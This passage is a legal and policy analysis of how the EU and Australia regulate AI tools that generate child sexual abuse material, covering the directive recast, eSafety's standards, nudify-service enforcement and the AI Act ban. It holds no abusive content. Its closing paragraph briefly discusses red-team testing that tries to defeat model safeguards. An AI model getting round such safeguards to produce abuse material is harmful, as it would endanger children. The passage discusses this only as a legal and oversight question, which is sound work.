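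Parliament took the opposite line from the Council. It adopted its position on 17 June 2025 by 599 votes to 2, with 62 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Combating the sexual abuse and sexual exploitation of children* (2025). Its press release on the vote, *Fight against child sexual abuse*, includes a promise that "lifelike AI material will be treated the same as real material". Negotiations were due to start within a week. By 3 March 2026 the two sides had agreed in principle on the directive's scope and some of its main definitions, according to Agence Europe's *Reform of CSAM directive takes shape at end of third interinstitutional negotiations*. They reached a provisional deal on 22 June.

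That deal is not yet law. Lawyers and officials continued to work on the text after June, according to ECPAT International's *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead*. BILL records that Parliament's civil liberties committee approved the deal on 4 November 2026, the planned date given in the EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire*. The full Parliament and the Council must also approve the text, but BILL shows no vote by either since then. Governments would then have three years to change their criminal law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused law updates, extended justice timelines* (2026). If the final votes happen in early 2027, some countries may not have the new offences until 2030.

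### The offence of making or supplying an AI tool

The deal will make it a crime to design or adapt an AI system to produce CSAM, or to acquire, possess or disseminate such a system, according to The Star's *EU to criminalise AI producing child sex abuse content* (2026). The newspaper gives the penalty as up to two years in prison. EU directives normally set the lowest maximum sentence that a country may adopt, so this probably means each country's maximum must be at least two years.

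The 2011 directive already requires member states to punish people who help others produce CSAM, but helping is a crime only if there is an offence to help with. The new rule lets police act when they find a system built to produce CSAM, even if they can't find any images or users. It also covers suppliers whose customers all live in countries where the customers' conduct is legal.

Jeroen Lenaers, the Dutch member who led Parliament's negotiators, denies that the offence threatens ordinary AI development. In *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online* (2026), he says it "targets intent and design" and does not apply to general-purpose or open AI models. Other accounts of the deal match his. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF welcomes political agreement on recast of EU Directive* (2026) refers to systems built specifically to create CSAM, and CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra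 el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal* describes systems "specifically designed or adapted" for that purpose.

On this description, a company that releases a general image generator commits no offence under this rule, even if some users abuse it or its training data contains photographs of abuse. The rule most clearly targets a person who adapts the same model to produce CSAM and passes the adapted model on. Someone who downloads the general model and uses it to make CSAM is guilty of producing CSAM, but not of possessing an illegal tool.

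The hard cases fall between these. A nudify service works on photographs of adults and children alike, so its owner can say that it was never designed for CSAM in particular. Someone who adapts a model for adult pornography can say the same, even if they know that it readily produces images of children and do nothing about it. If the final text requires a specific purpose, prosecutors will struggle with both. The EU has separately addressed part of this problem by adding a ban on AI-generated sexual deepfakes and child abuse material to its AI Act, according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*.

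Negotiators of the Budapest Convention faced the same difficulty in 2001 with hacking tools, many of which security professionals also use. According to the treaty's explanatory report, they considered covering only tools designed exclusively or specifically for crime, but rejected this as too narrow because it could make guilt almost impossible to prove. They also rejected a ban on every tool a criminal might use, and settled on tools designed or adapted "primarily" for committing an offence. A rule limited to specific purpose would be narrower than that compromise. It would give developers of open models more certainty, but would also give careful suppliers of abusive tools an incentive to advertise some other use.

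A ban on possessing AI tools could also affect researchers, police forces and AI companies, which may need to keep an abusive model to study it or to build ways of detecting what it produces. The 2011 directive punishes conduct only when it is committed "without right", a phrase that allows for medical, scientific and police work. Lenaers mentions no equivalent for AI tools, though he insists that the directive protects the legitimate AI sector. Without those words in a tool offence, these groups would have to rely on whatever defences their national law provides.

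### What the deal changes for private images

According to Lenaers, people who possess AI-generated CSAM have been in a "legal grey area" in some member states, and the material will now be illegal throughout the EU. Every member state will have to punish someone who shares a fully synthetic image, as in case B, even though the child does not exist. Case A, where the child is real, is covered too.

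Case C is less certain. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which had demanded an end to the personal-use exception, welcomed the deal and understands it to criminalise possession of AI-generated material. That response would be surprising if the exception had survived intact. But the deal could ban possession generally and still keep a narrow exception for the maker, as the 2011 directive does. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of child-protection groups that includes the IWF, was still waiting for the final text when it praised the agreement. If member states do keep the option, a person could lawfully make and keep an image, yet commit a crime by possessing an AI system designed to produce it.

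Danish police led Operation Cumberland, but none of this binds Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU criminal law and took no part in the 2011 directive. Danish courts have closed most of the gap by applying Danish law to fully synthetic images, but Denmark has no duty to create an offence of supplying AI tools. That could matter in the next operation like Cumberland, because under the European arrest warrant a country can generally refuse to surrender a suspect whose conduct is legal there. It cannot refuse on this ground for listed crimes, which include CSAM offences, if the maximum sentence in the country seeking the suspect is at least three years. If that country set a two-year maximum for the tool offence, Denmark could refuse to surrender a toolmaker unless Danish law also treated the conduct as a crime, for instance as complicity in producing the images.

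## Duties on AI companies and online services: Australia and the EU

Australia has imposed regulatory duties on AI services since 2024, and an EU ban on certain AI systems took effect on 2 December 2026. A regulatory duty applies to the company that runs a service. The regulator generally has to show only that the company probably lacked the safeguards the law requires, and does not need to find an offender or a victim. In a criminal case, prosecutors must usually prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person committed the act and intended to. The usual sanctions for breaching a regulatory duty are orders and fines, not prison.

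### What Australian criminal law already covers

Australia's federal Criminal Code uses a depiction test. Child abuse material includes sexual depictions of a person, or of a representation of a person, who is or appears to be under 18, if reasonable people would find the depiction offensive. Sharing an altered image (case A) or a fully synthetic one (case B) online is therefore a crime. In March 2024 a court in Tasmania sentenced a man to two years in prison over a collection that included many AI-generated images. The main federal offences require the use of the internet or a phone network, so making an image offline and keeping it (case C) generally falls under state law, which uses similar definitions.

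Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed going further in July 2025 with a private member's bill that would punish people who download tools for making child sexual abuse material. The maximum penalty was 15 years in prison, according to The Nightly's *Deepfake abuse app ban*. The Australian Government preferred to regulate the companies, and in *Taking stand against abusive technology* it promised to make them responsible for keeping abusive tools away from Australians.

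### Industry codes and industry standards

The Online Safety Act 2021 gives Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), powers over "class 1 material", which the national classification scheme has banned or probably would ban. The most serious subcategory, class 1A, covers child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence. Child sexual exploitation material includes depictions of someone who merely appears to be a child, so the duties also apply to fully synthetic images.

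The act leaves the details to industry codes and standards. Industry bodies draft a code, and eSafety registers it if it protects the community adequately. eSafety can write a standard itself, but only after asking the industry for a code, according to its *Explanatory Statement* (2024). Codes and standards are both binding, but eSafety can seek a penalty as soon as a company breaches a standard, whereas a company that breaches a code risks a penalty only if it then ignores a direction to comply. The maximum penalty is A$49.5 million per breach, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*.

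eSafety declined to register the industry's first draft of the code for search engines because companies had begun adding AI chatbots to their search engines and the draft did not cover what the chatbots might generate. The final code, in force since March 2024, requires search companies to reduce the risk that results include class 1A material, to prevent their built-in AI features from generating synthetic versions of it, and to review and improve those features regularly.

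### The standard for AI services and model platforms

Most other websites and apps come under eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024). It took effect on 22 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Online Safety Industry Standard 2024 under the Online Safety Act 2021*, and applies to foreign services to the extent that people in Australia use them.

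The strictest AI rules apply to a "high impact" generative AI service. A service falls into this category if its users can produce material with a machine learning model and it is capable of generating pornography or banned material. It escapes the category if its controls make the risk of this "immaterial". A mainstream image generator with effective filters may therefore be exempt, while a nudify service never could be. A high-impact service must:

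- prevent its AI features from generating child sexual exploitation material;
- regularly test its models for the risk that users could generate it, and promptly fix what the tests reveal;
- make its output distinguishable as AI-generated;
- warn Australian users who look for CSAM that accessing it is a crime, and direct them to reporting or support services;
- automatically detect CSAM in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it.

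A service that averaged at least 1,000,000 monthly active users in Australia over the previous calendar year must also invest in better safety technology.

A separate duty requires high-impact services to detect and remove "known" CSAM, meaning images that a government body or recognised expert organisation has verified and recorded in a shared database. A company does not have to use a particular technology to do this if using it is not "technically feasible or reasonably practicable", or would weaken encryption or create a systemic vulnerability. The company must then take appropriate alternative action, and eSafety can require it to justify its choice. The duty to prevent generation has no such exception, although a note to the standard accepts that some providers lack full control of the models they use. The duty to prevent generation matters more for AI-generated material, because a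 newly generated image is not in any database.

The rules are lighter for model distribution platforms, where users upload AI models for others to download. A platform's terms must require uploaders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their models will be used to generate child sexual exploitation material, and must let the platform suspend users and remove models. When a platform learns that an uploader has not taken those steps, it must enforce its terms, and if eSafety takes it to court, it must produce evidence of what it did. If it learns that someone in Australia has used a hosted model to generate the material, it must act even if nobody broke the terms, for example by limiting access to the model. It must also try to deter and disrupt misuse, but it does not have to test every model.

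Companies that sell pre-trained models to businesses have even fewer duties because the standard puts them in its lowest risk tier. The business that builds the model into a service for the public bears most of the responsibility. This makes sense where that business controls the filters, but it puts less pressure on the company best able to fix the model.

### Enforcement since 2025

In September 2025 eSafety formally warned a British company that ran three of the world's most widely used nudify services. Australians visited them about 100,000 times a month, and the services had featured in cases involving schoolchildren. According to eSafety, the company had no safeguards against the creation of child sexual exploitation material and advertised a "schoolgirl" option. The company withdrew the services from Australia that November.

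eSafety (2025) announced at the same time that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, had changed its terms. eSafety had warned it that Australians were downloading models from platforms like it and using them to depict real children, including survivors of abuse. The new terms require all account holders, not only Australians, to minimise the risk that the models they upload will be misused in this way. They closely follow the wording of the standard, so a regulator in one country has changed the contract for uploaders everywhere. But eSafety gave no figure for models removed, and terms of this kind do little unless the platform enforces them.

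Further codes that took effect on 9 March 2026 require AI services that can generate sexually explicit material to check users' ages. In May eSafety gave a nudify provider 14 days to comply. The provider was based in Argentina and had not responded to earlier contact, according to Digital Watch's *Australia’s regulator targets AI-nudify platform over child safety and deepfake risks*. Its service, which received 50,000 visits a month, then left Australia along with two related ones. By late June the seven most-used nudify services had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*.

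The seven include the three services that withdrew in 2025, which have since returned under new owners with age checks. An age check can keep out schoolchildren, who are responsible for many of the cases, but an adult who passes it can still upload a photograph of a child. The standard separately requires services to block such uploads, but eSafety's announcement did not mention whether the returning services do. eSafety's figures count visits rather than victims, so they do not show whether fewer children have been harmed. eSafety's head, Julie Inman Grant, called age checks "by no means a silver bullet" but argued that regulators need to keep making these tools harder to reach.

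### Australia's digital duty of care

On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed a law that replaces the codes and standards with a general duty on online services to keep users safe. An official review had concluded that the codes and standards were no longer sufficient for the scale of online harm, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the government made a deal with the Greens to pass the law. The duty takes effect in a year, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). A broad duty adapts to new technology more easily than the more precise existing rules, but the industry group DIGI has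 complained that the law is too vague for businesses to know how to comply.

New powers over nudify services already apply. eSafety can order the removal or blocking of an app or website built or used mainly to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. In its September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) required app stores and search engines that received a notice to remove the app, links to it and advertising for it within 24 hours. Because the test covers actual use, an owner cannot avoid an order by claiming to have designed the tool for something else. The power would not cover a general image generator that some people misuse, since making fake nudes is not its main use.

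### The EU ban

In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and the Council has since given its final approval. The ban covers AI systems that create CSAM, or that create sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* lists three prohibited acts:

- placing a system on the EU market for the purpose of creating such content;
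- placing a system on the EU market without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent its creation;
- using a system, as a deployer, for the purpose of creating it.

The second prohibition has the widest reach. A company can breach it simply by neglecting safety, so it applies to general-purpose image generators, whereas the offence of supplying AI tools in the planned EU directive depends on what a system was built for. The agreement as announced did not define "reasonable", so regulators and courts will have to define it. Judging by Australia's standard, they might expect filters, regular testing and prompt repairs. The hardest case will probably be a developer who includes filters that any user can switch off.

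The AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices. The maximum is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudify business with an annual turnover of €2 million would risk at most €140,000, so an order to leave the market may matter more to it than the fine.

The AI Act does not treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so someone making abuse images at home is a matter for criminal law. The act's ban refers to AI systems, which it distinguishes from the models inside them, so a platform that only hosts downloadable models could argue that the ban does not apply to it. Australia's standard expressly covers such platforms. However, the AI Act applies directly in every EU member state, including Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU criminal law.

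Separate EU rules deal with detecting CSAM in private messages. A temporary exemption from privacy law had allowed companies to scan for it voluntarily, but it lapsed in 2026. On 9 July, opponents in the European Parliament failed to block its revival because their 314 votes to 276 fell short of the required absolute majority of 360. Members also voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), and the text went back to national governments for approval. A permanent, more contentious law was still stalled in negotiations, according to Stan's *EU Parliament revives child-abuse scanning bill* (2026).

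### Can these duties work?

Critics point out that a regulator cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. Removing the model from a platform does not affect copies already on private computers, and no company is left to filter what those copies produce. eSafety's response is to act on consumer services, the models behind them and the platforms that host them, all at once. This may stop a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate, because he or she is likely to use whatever is easy to find, but only the criminal law can deal with a determined adult who already has a model. In *Australia set to ban ‘nudify’ apps. How will it work?*, Nicola Henry, a researcher at RMIT University in Melbourne, similarly calls a ban on nudify services an important step that will not stop the harm on its own.

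Offshore companies may withdraw from Australia even when it would struggle to collect a fine from them. A small firm in Argentina did so, perhaps because eSafety can have a service removed from search results. But withdrawal protects only Australians who do not disguise their location. The services remain available elsewhere unless other countries also act, which is one reason the EU ban matters outside Europe.

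Privacy is a harder problem, because companies can't detect abuse in prompts and outputs without inspecting what their users do. Australia's standard and the European Parliament's position both limit detection duties to protect encryption, which keeps conversations private but leaves some abuse undetected. Detection is less of a privacy problem for an image generator that runs on a company's own servers than for a messaging service, because the company already processes every request. DIGI also objects to a provision in the new Australian law that lets regulators investigate platforms through fake accounts. The government has added privacy safeguards, and a regulator that could only ask companies about their filters would have no way to check their answers.

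Australia's standard requires companies to test whether their models can generate child sexual exploitation material, but testing may itself produce an illegal image, and the standard gives no immunity from prosecution. The Criminal Code has defences for developing content filters in good faith and for research that a minister has approved, but it is unclear whether either covers a deliberate attempt to defeat a model's safeguards. A cautious company may therefore check only that its filters refuse certain requests, and learn little about what the model could do without those filters. Prosecutors are unlikely to pursue a company for a test that the regulator requires, but independent researchers are at greater risk of prosecution because they have no such duty to test.
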